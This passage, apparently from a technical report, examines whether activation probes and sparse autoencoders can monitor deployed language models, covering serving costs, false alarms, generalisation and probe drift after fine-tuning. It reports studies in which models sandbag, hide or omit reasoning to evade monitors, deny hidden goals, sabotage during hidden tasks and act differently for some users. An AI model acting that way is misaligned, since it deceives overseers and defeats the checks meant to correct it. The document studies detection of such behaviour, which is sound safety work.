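Attaching monitoring code to a model in the usual way can make the model much slower. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that tests probes on live servers, found that this method forced the server to turn off CUDA graphs, which speed up generation by replaying a recorded sequence of operations on the graphics chip. With one request at a time, each token took 194% longer on vLLM and 76% longer on SGLang. The extra time was close to zero when the project made the probe's reading step part of the recorded sequence, but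 this requires someone to modify the server.

Prefix caching, in which a server saves its work on text it has already processed, also complicates monitoring. If a whole prompt is in the cache, the server recomputes only the last token. *ProbeX* found that monitors that read earlier tokens missed 94.4% of those tokens when many requests began with the same text, and that recomputing everything more than halved the number of requests the server could handle. A probe on the last token still worked, but McKenzie and colleagues got their worst results from last-token probes. The bank could instead save each token's score when the server first processes it, since later text doesn't change the activations of earlier tokens. vLLM's export stores activations in the same memory system as the cache, so it should also avoid the problem.

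### What the developer would still have to supply

The bank can do a lot with the weights and public tools, so it mainly needs the developer to supply a few hundred labelled examples of each type of failure, along with harmless examples that resemble them.

The developer should also supply the code that turns those examples into a probe, the layer and token rule it used, and the probe's performance on a separate test set. The bank would first use these to rebuild the probe on the original model. If the developer reported an AUC of 0.95 and the bank got 0.94, the bank could move on to its fine-tuned model. If the bank got 0.60, it probably read the wrong layer or made some other mistake. The package would also need the model identifier and test prompts that belong on any probe's card.

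Outsiders can apply a good method to models that its developers didn't make. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code for one such method, natural language autoencoders. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, applied another Anthropic method, the Jacobian Lens, to Kimi K3 and a Qwen model. Before a model writes anything, this lens shows which words the model is likely to use.

At minimum, the insurer needs a stable name for each version of the closed model and some notice before the developer replaces it. The insurer could then test its reviewer on the new version's answers before customers see them.

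## Whether reading internals catches what text monitoring misses

A bank that builds its own probe has to collect labelled failures, modify its serving software and employ someone who can maintain the probe. It could instead pay for a language model to read its agent's messages and tool calls. Developers have little reason to share internal artifacts with deployers unless monitoring activations has some advantage over monitoring text.

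People often conflate two claims about monitoring activations. The first is that a probe can raise the same alarms as a good text monitor with less compute. The second is that a probe can raise alarms that no text monitor could. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the evidence for the second is newer and much more limited.

### Cheaper detection and additional detection

If a customer asks the insurer's chatbot how to fake a burglary, the text contains everything needed to judge the request, so a good enough text monitor will catch it. A probe's only possible advantage there is using less compute. But suppose two models answer a customer's question with "I don't know". One lacks the information, while the other learned during training to withhold it. Their texts are identical, so only a method that draws on the model itself could tell them apart.

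Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, states that a monitor that reads activations can outperform one that reads the transcript only on questions the transcript doesn't settle. This holds for an ideal text monitor, but real ones make mistakes, so a probe can beat a weak one even when the answer is in the text. A probe's higher score therefore doesn't prove that it detects anything missing from the transcript. It helps to check how the researchers decided which cases were bad, because if someone decided by reading the transcript, a better text monitor could identify those cases too.

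### Why probes cost so little

A separate monitor with 12 billion parameters needs roughly 700,000 times as many arithmetic operations per token as McKenzie and colleagues' probe. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for every token it reads, so the monitor needs about 24 billion. The probe reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B, where each token's activation has 8,192 numbers. It multiplies each activation by two learned vectors, one that scores the token and one that sets its weight, which takes about 33,000 operations.

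This saving depends on the main model computing the activations anyway. A company that had to run a 70-billion-parameter model just to get activations for the probe would save nothing.

To train the probe, McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write messages that fit them. They discarded examples that were ambiguous or that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily. They tested the probe on six outside datasets, which included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations involving tools. The probe's mean AUC was above 0.91, about the same as for text monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The largest text monitors, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better.

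The probe improved significantly with as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting, and with more it overtook the best prompted text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues didn't give the text monitors these examples, so the comparison favours the probe.

GPT-4o also labelled the test data by reading the text. A perfect text monitor could therefore have scored 1, so the experiment can't show that reading internals catches anything text monitoring must miss. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge this and list as an open question whether some dangerous states can be detected only from a model's internals.

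The saving is worth far more to some companies than to others. If the bank's 100,000 daily messages average 1,000 tokens and a small text monitor costs $0.10 per million tokens, monitoring everything costs $10 a day, much less than an engineer's time. But a developer that serves billions of conversations, or a deployer that wants a strong model to check every step of a long-running agent, might not monitor at all without the saving.

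### False alarms when harm is rare

A cheap monitor is useful even if most of its alarms are wrong. Suppose a company handles one million conversations, of which one in a thousand is harmful, and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful ones with a false-positive rate of 1%. There are 1,000 harmful conversations, so the monitor catches 900. It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

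$$\frac{\pi\,t}{\pi\,t + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

where π is the share of conversations that are harmful, t is the share of those that the monitor catches and q is its false-positive rate. Here it is 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%.

| Monitor | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% caught, 1% false positives | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 90% caught, 0.1% false positives | 900 | 999 | 47% |
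| McKenzie and colleagues' best probe (43%, 1%) | 430 | 9,990 | 4% |
| Their best text monitor (55%, 1%) | 550 | 9,990 | 5% |

The last two rows apply those monitors' error rates to the same million conversations.

The monitor in the first row would still work well as a first filter. It reduces a million conversations to 10,890, so a slower second monitor has to read only about 1.1% of the traffic. If the second monitor also catches 90% of harmful cases and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, 810 true alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 89% of the remaining alarms are correct.

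That calculation optimistically assumes that the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. If the first monitor wrongly flags a harmless conversation, the second is probably more likely than usual to flag it too. If the second wrongly flagged 20% of those conversations, about 2,000 false alarms would remain and only 29% of the final alarms would be correct.

The second monitor also never receives the 100 harmful conversations that the first one missed, so the first filter should have a loose threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' probes caught far more cases at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%. Those rates are far too high for blocking customers, but a first filter with them can still cut the cost of the second stage by more than half. In one of their tests, a text monitor that read only the 40% of cases the probe was least certain about did as well as the same monitor reading every case.

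### Probes that learn the wrong thing

A filter's error rates are useful only if they hold on the company's own traffic. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes can perform much worse on new prompts. They trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, using one set of malicious prompts and one set of ordinary instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sets, but caught only 0 to 43% of the prompts in two new malicious sets.

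Moving the threshold wouldn't have fixed this. One probe for Llama-3.1-70B flagged 5.4% of a new set of harmless prompts but only 0.5% of a new set of malicious ones.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful part of each malicious prompt but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these harmless prompts correctly and flagged the rest. When GPT-4o reworded the same harmless prompts, accuracy rose to 83 to 100%. The probes had apparently learned how malicious prompts in their training data were phrased. They also reacted to particular words, flagging 40 to 80% of harmless questions such as how to "kill" a Python process.

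Classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on prompts from the original sets, with most above 95% accuracy. High accuracy on familiar data therefore doesn't require access to a model's internals. Wang and colleagues didn't test the word-count classifiers on the new sets, so it isn't clear whether they or the probes would have been more accurate there.

When asked whether each prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly 96.5 to 100% of the time, including on the two malicious sets where the probes failed. This was the most damaging result for the probes because the models could make the distinction that the probes missed.

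These probes were weak, though, because they were trained on small, narrow datasets and read only the last token. The probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained on varied data was much more reliable, but it still wrongly flagged a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" to collect a food delivery. When they removed the word "emergency", the probe no longer flagged the question. A deployer should therefore test any probe on harmless messages that contain alarming words, and on harmful messages that don't.

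### Asking the model, probing it, or both

Asking the model several questions about a conversation can take less computation if the questions come after the conversation. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, placed their questions there, so the model had to process the conversation only once for any number of questions. With a 1,000-token conversation and ten questions of 30 tokens each, the model processes 1,300 tokens instead of 10,300.

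Tillman and Mossing, both at OpenAI, compared several ways of monitoring a version of GPT-4o. One was to ask the model a yes-or-no question and compare the probabilities of the two answers. Another was to train a probe on its activations without asking anything. A third was to ask the question and train a probe on the activations at the end of the question. The tasks were to detect harassment, violence, positive film reviews and wrong answers to obscure factual questions.

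Asking the model worked well and needed no training data, but every kind of probe could beat it with enough labelled examples. Of the probes, those used after a question needed the fewest examples and usually worked well on new kinds of text.

Tillman and Mossing also trained a classifier on both the model's answer and the probe's score, but it did no better than the better of the two alone. McKenzie and colleagues, by contrast, found that combining a probe with a text monitor often helped, but most of their text monitors were different models from the one they probed. When they added the probe to their strongest text monitor, which was the probed model itself, peak accuracy didn't improve. The benefit may therefore have come from combining the judgments of two different models, which adding a second text monitor could also do.

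Tillman and Mossing found that classifiers using SAE features beat plain probes on most tasks. They recommend these classifiers when training an SAE is practical but asking the model extra questions is not. The SAE's benefits largely disappeared once the researchers asked the model a question, and in two of four tests on new languages or formats, the SAE-based classifiers generalised worse than plain probes. These results are somewhat better than Google DeepMind's, but the gain is small for an SAE with 512,000 features, trained on 136 billion tokens of pretraining data.

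The probes' lead was clearest in detecting wrong answers to obscure questions. They might have caught errors that text monitoring would miss, since a model's activations could represent doubt that its answers don't express. But the probe might also have learned which kinds of question GPT-4o tends to get wrong, which a text classifier could learn from the same examples. Tillman and Mossing didn't train such a classifier or let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller text model, fine-tuned for moderation, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

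A plain probe has an advantage over any question because it adds nothing to the conversation. Tillman and Mossing point out that a monitoring question might prompt a deceptive model to cover for itself, particularly if the monitor and the monitored model share the same weights.

### Written reasoning is becoming a weaker guide

Text monitors have benefited from models that write out their reasoning before they act. A payments agent that writes "the user hasn't approved this, but I'll send it anyway" is easy to catch. The system card for GPT-6 Astra suggests that deployers shouldn't count on this continuing.

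OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions about their own reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, Astra was told to think about anything except the question. Its reasoning described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and Astra then gave the correct answer.

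Astra can also do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves 30.9-minute maths problems half the time, while Sol reaches that rate on 3.6-minute problems. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. Lindsey reports a similar trend at Anthropic, where Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

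Text monitoring can miss sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, because a wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model knew the right one. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught less than 11% of the questions Astra had sandbagged, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Part of OpenAI's production monitoring, which has access to the whole transcript, caught almost none for either model.

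Monitors have much less trouble with visible misbehaviour. When OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a decoy server, Astra wrote less if it was told that its reasoning was being monitored, and some successful attacks came with no reasoning at all. But a monitor that also saw its actions caught every attack. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, in one case because Astra hid stolen figures in more conspicuous places.

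OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that most of the worrying results come from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. Astra also couldn't hide long calculations inside unrelated reasoning. The decline of written reasoning weakens text monitors, but it doesn't show that probes can catch what those monitors miss. OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as one of several alternatives.

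Many deployers never see a model's full reasoning. During its tests, the UK AI Security Institute received only summaries of the reasoning through the ordinary API, and on long cybersecurity tasks up to 80% of those summaries were missing. A deployer with the same access is monitoring mostly actions and answers.

### Lies that look the same as honest answers

The most direct evidence that reading internals catches more than text monitoring comes from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) in *Telling FIBS*, a study by the research organisation FAR.AI. They collected about 163,000 transcripts, half of them containing a statement that the model had reason to know was false, and trained probes to detect these falsehoods. Some of the probes were much larger than a linear probe and read many tokens and six layers at once.

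In one set of tests, agents had a hidden task, such as sabotage, alongside their normal work. The best probe had an AUC of 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the strongest text monitor, and on another the AUCs were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the largest Qwen model, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the sabotage began than the text monitor did.

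Even so, this is mostly evidence that probes make detection cheaper. The sabotage was visible in the agents' actions, and the text monitors didn't have access to the agents' reasoning or system prompts. The probes read activations from agents that had received the hidden instructions, so they may have benefited from information the text monitors lacked. Some leading commercial models also performed poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests.

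A different test more closely resembles the case of the two models that both say "I don't know". Researchers had fine-tuned copies of a Qwen model to pursue different hidden goals and deny having them. When asked about a particular goal, two copies gave the same denial but only one was lying, so a monitor that read only those denials could not have identified the lie. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false-positive rate of 3%.

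The results varied across the eight hidden goals, and the probe's median AUC was 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried adding the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No". This simpler method had a median AUC of 0.913. So the test supports the view that some lies can be detected only with access to the model that told them, but it doesn't show that a probe is necessary. A deployer might need only token probabilities, which some APIs provide.

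The probe did worst, with an AUC of 0.63, on a copy trained to sandbag in maths. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this copy may not have believed it had a hidden goal until it was shown an example of its behaviour. With such an example, the AUC rose to 0.93. The low score without an example matters because text monitors are also weakest at detecting sandbagging.

Another copy steered business customers towards a fictional cloud company but behaved normally with free users. It denied having this goal to both groups. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers and 2% of those to free users, perhaps because the model represented itself as having the goal only with business customers. If so, a developer could test a model before release and find nothing, while a deployer's traffic triggered the behaviour. That would be a good reason to monitor activations in live use.

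Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and other methods supported the finding. But trusting individual NLA descriptions would be risky. Denamganaï used one released NLA's reconstructor to check whether a description favoured a true account of an activation over a false one. The true account won all 320 comparisons with accounts of other conversations. When the false account differed from the true one in a single claim, the true account won only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. There were only 35 such cases, but many alarms would depend on a single claim, such as whether the user had approved a payment.

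### An experiment that could settle the second claim

Sandbagging would make a good test. Researchers could remove knowledge of some subject from one copy of an open-weight model and train another copy to keep the knowledge but give wrong answers. They would then select questions on which both copies gave exactly the same wrong answer, so that the label for each answer came from the training record rather than the text. If a text monitor did better than guessing on these pairs, the pairs wouldn't be properly matched.

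A probe could still pass the test by detecting traces of the second copy's training rather than deception. To rule this out, the test should include questions the second copy honestly can't answer, which the probe should not flag. The researchers should train the probe on other kinds of deception and fix its threshold in advance. They should also compare it with asking the model directly, since that worked just as well for detecting hidden goals.

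A second part of the experiment would measure how much this matters in ordinary use. Suppose a text monitor that reads everything available catches 900 of 1,000 known failures with a 1% false-positive rate. The researchers then add a probe, which catches 40 of the remaining 100 but raises the false-positive rate to 2%. They could instead have allowed the text monitor a 2% false-positive rate or added a second text monitor. If the better of those options caught 35 of the 100, the probe's net contribution would be five cases.

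The hardest part is finding failures that nobody planted. When a model misbehaves without having been trained to, there is usually no training record showing what it had learned. If researchers label the case from its text instead, they can only test whether reading internals detects the same failures with less compute, not whether it catches failures that text monitoring misses. Developers are best placed to find unplanted failures because they can rerun a suspicious conversation with small changes and search the training data for a cause. For a closed model, only the developer could run the experiment, so the insurer would depend on the developer to publish the result.

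## Whether the artifacts stay valid after fine-tuning

A probe is of little use to the bank if it stops working on the bank's fine-tuned model, even if it can catch failures that no text monitor could. The developer can't check in advance whether the probe will still work, because it never sees the fine-tuned model. The bank may not notice the problem, since a probe that no longer works still produces scores that look normal.

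### Two models, four probes and twelve updates

In the most direct test, Duan trained probes on a model, froze them, changed the model and measured the probes' AUC again on the same prompts. The test covered two chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and four kinds of probe. Three were for detecting harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal data, respectively. The fourth had to distinguish safe from unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of 450 questions in which both the safe and the unsafe ones contain the same alarming words.

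Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. Six used LoRA. Duan trained three adapters, one each on general instructions, refusals and removing personal data, and ran each both as a separate add-on and merged into the weights. The last update was QLoRA, which trains a LoRA on top of a model already quantized to 4 bits. Combining the updates with six layers and five versions of each probe gave 2,520 cases, excluding three quantization methods that were unavailable for Gemma.

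| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by 0.05 or more | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, five methods | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Separate and merged LoRA gave almost identical results, so the damage comes from the change in the weights, not from how the server applies it. The evidence is narrower than the number of cases suggests, because all the fine-tuning cases come from eight adapters, four per model.

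The results depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cases for personal data, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for XSTest. These percentages include quantization, which did almost no harm and accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops. For fine-tuning alone, the rate must therefore be between 82 and 86% for personal data and between 8 and 12% for XSTest.

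This is a problem for the bank, whose correspondence is full of names and account numbers. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow feature, which fine-tuning may displace more easily than a broad one such as harmfulness. One of the adapters also changed how the models handle personal data, which probably degraded the personal-data probe further.

The high-stakes probe lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the kind of strict threshold a bank would use, the share of cases it caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points. In a check on 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 in AUC, compared with 0.030 for probes that read the prompt. The response figure is probably more relevant to the bank, which wants to monitor what its agent does.

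### Realignment

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The models still represented distinctions such as harmful versus harmless requests, but in different directions from the ones the old probes measured.

This suggests a repair that needs no labels. Realignment fits a map from the changed model's activations back to the original's, then applies the old probe to the result:

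$$\text{score}(x) = h\big(A\,\varphi'(x)\big)$$

Here φ′(x) is the changed model's activation for prompt x, A is a matrix and h is the old probe. Suppose each activation has two numbers and the old probe's score is the first. Before fine-tuning, a harmful prompt produced (2, 0) and scored 2. If fine-tuning rotates every activation by 90 degrees, the same prompt produces (0, 2) and scores 0. If A rotates activations back by 90 degrees, it restores (2, 0) and the old probe works again.

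To find A, an engineer runs the same prompts through both models and pairs up the activations. A common method is to choose the matrix that minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert A\,\varphi'(x_i) - \varphi(x_i) \rVert^2$$

where φ(x) is the original model's activation. Nobody has to say which prompts are harmful.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them, and realignment repaired the other 111. A probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but the average results for personal data and harmful requests were close to those on the original models. For personal data, AUC had fallen by 0.13 to 0.15 and returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Random rotations and deliberately mismatched pairs didn't work, so the repair depends on correct pairing.

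The same idea can work between models that differ much more. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted maps between small and large models of the same family. A probe trained on a 70-million-parameter model was about as accurate on a 160-million-parameter model as a probe trained directly on the larger one. SAEs didn't carry over as well, but starting from a transferred SAE cut the computing needed to train a new one by 30 to 50%.

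Realignment requires activations from both the old and the new model, which the bank can get as long as it keeps the original weights. If each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, A has 16.8 million entries, and an engineer needs at least 4,096 independent pairs of activations to determine it, or fewer if the map is restricted. A bank that handles 100,000 messages a day can easily collect enough pairs. A company that bought a fine-tuned model without the original would need the developer to supply the original's activations on a fixed set of prompts. This is one of the better reasons for developers to publish reference activations.

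The bank would still need labelled examples to check whether the repair had worked. A map that fits ordinary correspondence well could fit rare dangerous messages badly, and the bank could not detect this from unlabelled data.

### Probes that survived heavier training

Tsatsos got a much more encouraging result. The experiment took a probe from each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied it, unchanged, to two successors of that model, the developer's chat version and a distilled version. DeepSeek made the distilled version by training the base model on about 800,000 examples curated with its stronger reasoning model, R1.

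On XSTest, the probes had AUCs of 0.878 to 0.931 on the base models, and moving to a successor changed these by −0.011 to +0.027. On prompts from a second benchmark, OR-Bench, the changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053.

The models' internal geometry had nevertheless changed considerably. Tsatsos defined the safety direction as the average activation on unsafe prompts minus the average on safe ones. This direction turned by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Under the simplifying assumption that only this rotation weakens a probe, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts, or about 87% for a turn of 30 degrees. The probes kept 88 to 98% on the distilled models, more than this formula gives in all four cases, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that the probes ignore.

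Directions unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts, and the size of the rotation didn't predict how a probe's AUC would change. So a bank can't tell whether its probe still works by measuring how far the activations have moved.

Tsatsos also checked whether the probes did more than detect alarming words. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, well below the probes. On OR-Bench it scored 0.640, while the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840. The weakest probe was barely better than counting characters, so it may not be worth running even if it still works after an update.

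### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both used XSTest, which was Duan's most stable monitor, with a median loss of 0.005. Tsatsos's result therefore agrees with the most favourable quarter of Duan's results, but provides no evidence about probes for personal data.

However, XSTest probes aren't always stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated the XSTest part of Duan's experiment on two Qwen2.5 models, including the 7-billion-parameter model Duan used. They fine-tuned the models on just 256 or 512 examples of refusals. The AUC of ordinary probes fell by 0.05 to 0.10 on average, which is about Duan's threshold for a large drop.

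The difference may come partly from which tokens the probes read. Duan's probe reads the final token, which belongs to the chat template around the user's text, while Tsatsos's reads the last eight tokens of the text itself. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on questions such as whether an AI had written a text, and swapped activations between training stages at chosen positions. From the middle layers on, swapping the activations after the text transferred the change in the model's answers, while swapping those on the text did not. A probe at the end of a chat-formatted prompt therefore reads one of the positions that post-training seems to alter most, although Laubrock studied judgments other than harmfulness.

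The kind of training also differed. Refusal training directly targets how a model responds to harmful requests, while distillation from a reasoning model has a different aim. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chat models in Tsatsos's study had presumably learned to refuse requests too. Tsatsos also tested models trained only by reinforcement learning. Their activations had hardly changed and the probes' AUC had moved by at most 0.002, but this was a preliminary run with a few checkpoints from one project.

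The amount of training isn't a good guide to the damage, since 256 refusals did more than 800,000 reasoning examples. Applying both token rules to the same set of updates would help settle which of these explanations is right. Until someone does this, the bank should assume its own fine-tuning could be one of the harmful kinds.

### A perfect ranking with a useless threshold

Even an unchanged AUC doesn't show that a probe still works. Suppose every safe prompt scores −1, every unsafe prompt scores +1, and the monitor raises an alarm above 0. The AUC is 1 and the monitor makes no mistakes. Fine-tuning then adds 1.5 to every score, so safe prompts score 0.5 and unsafe ones 2.5. The AUC is still 1 because every unsafe prompt still scores higher than every safe one, but the monitor now flags everything. At the bank, that would be 99,980 false alarms a day. If fine-tuning had instead subtracted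 1.5, the monitor would have missed all 20 dangerous messages.

Tsatsos's probes had a milder form of this problem. At their default threshold, they flagged 29 to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but aren't. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38 to 68%, even though the AUC changed little and rose in two of the four families. Duan's figures don't capture such failures, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and the catch rate at 1% false positives applies only if someone has reset it.

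The bank can easily reset the threshold without labels. It could score 1,000 recent messages, nearly all of them harmless, and put the threshold just below the tenth-highest score, which would restore a false-positive rate of about 1%. But the bank still wouldn't know how many of the dangerous messages the probe now catches, because those 1,000 messages would contain only 0.2 dangerous ones on average.

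### Probes that measure distances to anchors

Bakker and Louizos, at Qualcomm AI Research, tried to build probes that depend less on one model's internal coordinates. They choose a fixed set of example texts, called anchors, and describe each new text by how far its activations lie from those of each anchor:

$$R(x) = \big(s(g(x), g(a_1)), \dots, s(g(x), g(a_k))\big), \qquad s(u,v) = \arccos\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

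In this formula, g(x) joins the activations from all layers into one vector, a₁ to a_k are the anchors, and s is the angle between two vectors. The probe is a linear classifier that takes the k angles as input, where k is usually 300 or 600.

Suppose a text's activation is (1, 0) and two anchors have activations (0, 1) and (1, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 90 and 45 degrees. If a second model has the same arrangement rotated by a quarter turn, the three vectors become (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (−1, 1), but the angles stay the same. The anchored probe would therefore give the same score on both models, while an ordinary probe would fail on the second. This can work even if the models differ in width or number of layers.

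To test this, Bakker and Louizos trained anchored probes on some models and applied them to others without using labels from those models. They chose which model's probe to transfer by testing the candidates on other models for which they had labels.

| What the probe predicts | AUC, probe trained on the same model | AUC, probe from another model |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe exchanges, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | 0.864 |
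| Unsafe exchanges, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a maths solution will be correct | 0.818 | 0.780 |
| The same, for GPT-OSS-20B | 0.787 | 0.524 |

On average, the transferred safety probes kept 85% of the original probes' advantage over guessing, but they lost more at low false-positive rates. Llama Guard, a text monitor, supplied the labels for these two tests, so the results show that a lower-compute substitute for that monitor can transfer between models.

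In the last row, a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B could predict whether the model's solution was heading for the right answer, so the model did represent this information. The probe from another model did little better than chance. The reason may be that GPT-OSS is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only part of the network, but the comparison can't separate this from other differences. Transferred probes worked well on GPT-OSS for trivia questions, so success on one task doesn't guarantee success on another. A bank would need labelled examples to know whether a transferred probe worked.

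Anchored probes did better than ordinary ones after fine-tuning. In the repeat of Duan's experiment, they lost between 0.001 and 0.012 on the 7-billion-parameter model and between 0.033 and 0.042 on the smaller one. The quarter-circle argument doesn't explain this, because Bakker and Louizos kept the anchors' activations from the original model. When they ran the anchors through the updated model instead, the results were often about the same and sometimes worse. Anchored probes that read a single layer did worse than ordinary probes on the larger model in most settings, so much of the benefit may come from combining several layers, which an ordinary probe could also do.

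A developer that released an anchored probe for use after fine-tuning would have to include the anchors' original activations, or the texts the bank would need to compute them. For a model with 32 layers of 4,096 numbers each, the activations for 300 anchors come to about 39 million numbers, and the probe itself adds 301.

### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make an SAE outdated even if it still reconstructs the model's activations well, because its features may now mean something slightly different. The SAE may also reconstruct the new activations badly.

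Early evidence on reconstruction was mostly good. Tsatsos describes a 2024 experiment by Kissane and colleagues, who used SAEs trained on base models to reconstruct the activations of the corresponding chat models. They replaced the chat model's activations with the reconstruction and measured how much of its ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, the base model's SAE preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for an SAE trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's SAE did poorly.

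*Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) tested more recent Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. According to Tsatsos's summary, SAEs from base models reconstructed chat activations 7 to 8% worse, and the features remained relevant but became active in different patterns. A description written for the original model, such as "requests for passwords", might therefore fit the new one less well. Google's decision to train separate SAEs for its chat models makes sense given these results, but the bank would have to train its own for its private version.

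Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, shows that such changes are easy to overlook. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four separate tasks and compared its activations before and after, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity never fell below 0.96. But when Chopra passed the same activations through a frozen SAE from Gemma Scope 2, the similarity between the features before and after fine-tuning fell as low as 0.56 in a late layer. Fine-tuning on just 50 examples of tool calling lowered it to 0.87 in that layer.

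The high figures for raw activations may understate the change. Tsatsos points out that a few coordinates with very large values dominate a raw cosine, so it can stay near 1 while thousands of smaller coordinates change. The low figures for features may overstate the change, since a feature switches on only above a threshold and a small change can flip it. Neither figure measures how many dangerous messages an SAE-based monitor would miss after fine-tuning. Measuring that would require a test like Duan's, with features in place of probes.

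### Small numerical differences between servers

A model's activations for the same input can change even when its weights don't. A server handles several requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the order can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

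Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how changes in batch size and number format affected 768 probes that classified film reviews and text-message spam from the activations of three models. The changes altered only 0.076% of verdicts, or about one in 1,300, when the probes used activations from the prompt, but 2.8% when they used activations from the twentieth token of the model's answer.

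Most of the second figure came from changes in the text. Rounding sometimes made the model produce a different word, which changed how the answer continued. Where the two runs had produced different tokens, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched. Accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points, because about as many verdicts became right as became wrong, so a bank that compared only accuracy would have missed most of the changes.

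This helps with the acceptance test for a probe's card, where the bank compares its scores on 200 prompts with the developer's. Rounding alone should change the verdict on an average of about 0.15 prompts out of the 200. If more than four verdicts change, something else is wrong, such as the layer or the weights. The test should use prompts or fixed text, not freshly generated answers. Khatri warns that safety probes with strict thresholds may be more sensitive to rounding than probes for film reviews.

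One combination failed outright because Gemma 3 4B produced numbers too large for a common 16-bit format, and most of its recorded activations were not valid numbers. A monitor should report an error in that case instead of a score.

### When the drift is the signal

Reference activations can help deployers see how fine-tuning has changed a model. The bank runs the developer's fixed prompts through its fine-tuned model and compares the resulting activations with the original record.

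Drift is a nuisance, however, when a deployer uses reference activations to spot strange messages in live traffic. In the earlier three-number example, ordinary activations averaged (1, 0, 0.5), and the second number had a standard deviation of 1. If fine-tuning adds 3 to that number for every message, a typical message now lies at a distance of 3 from the old mean, and an anomaly detector with its threshold set at 3 would keep flagging ordinary messages. The bank would have to record a new mean and covariance from its own harmless traffic, which it can do without the developer.

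To describe the drift itself, researchers need fixed coordinates, and a frozen SAE can supply them. *From Weights to Features* (2026) compares each feature's value in the model being trained with its value in the original. The average drift of feature i over a set S of tokens is

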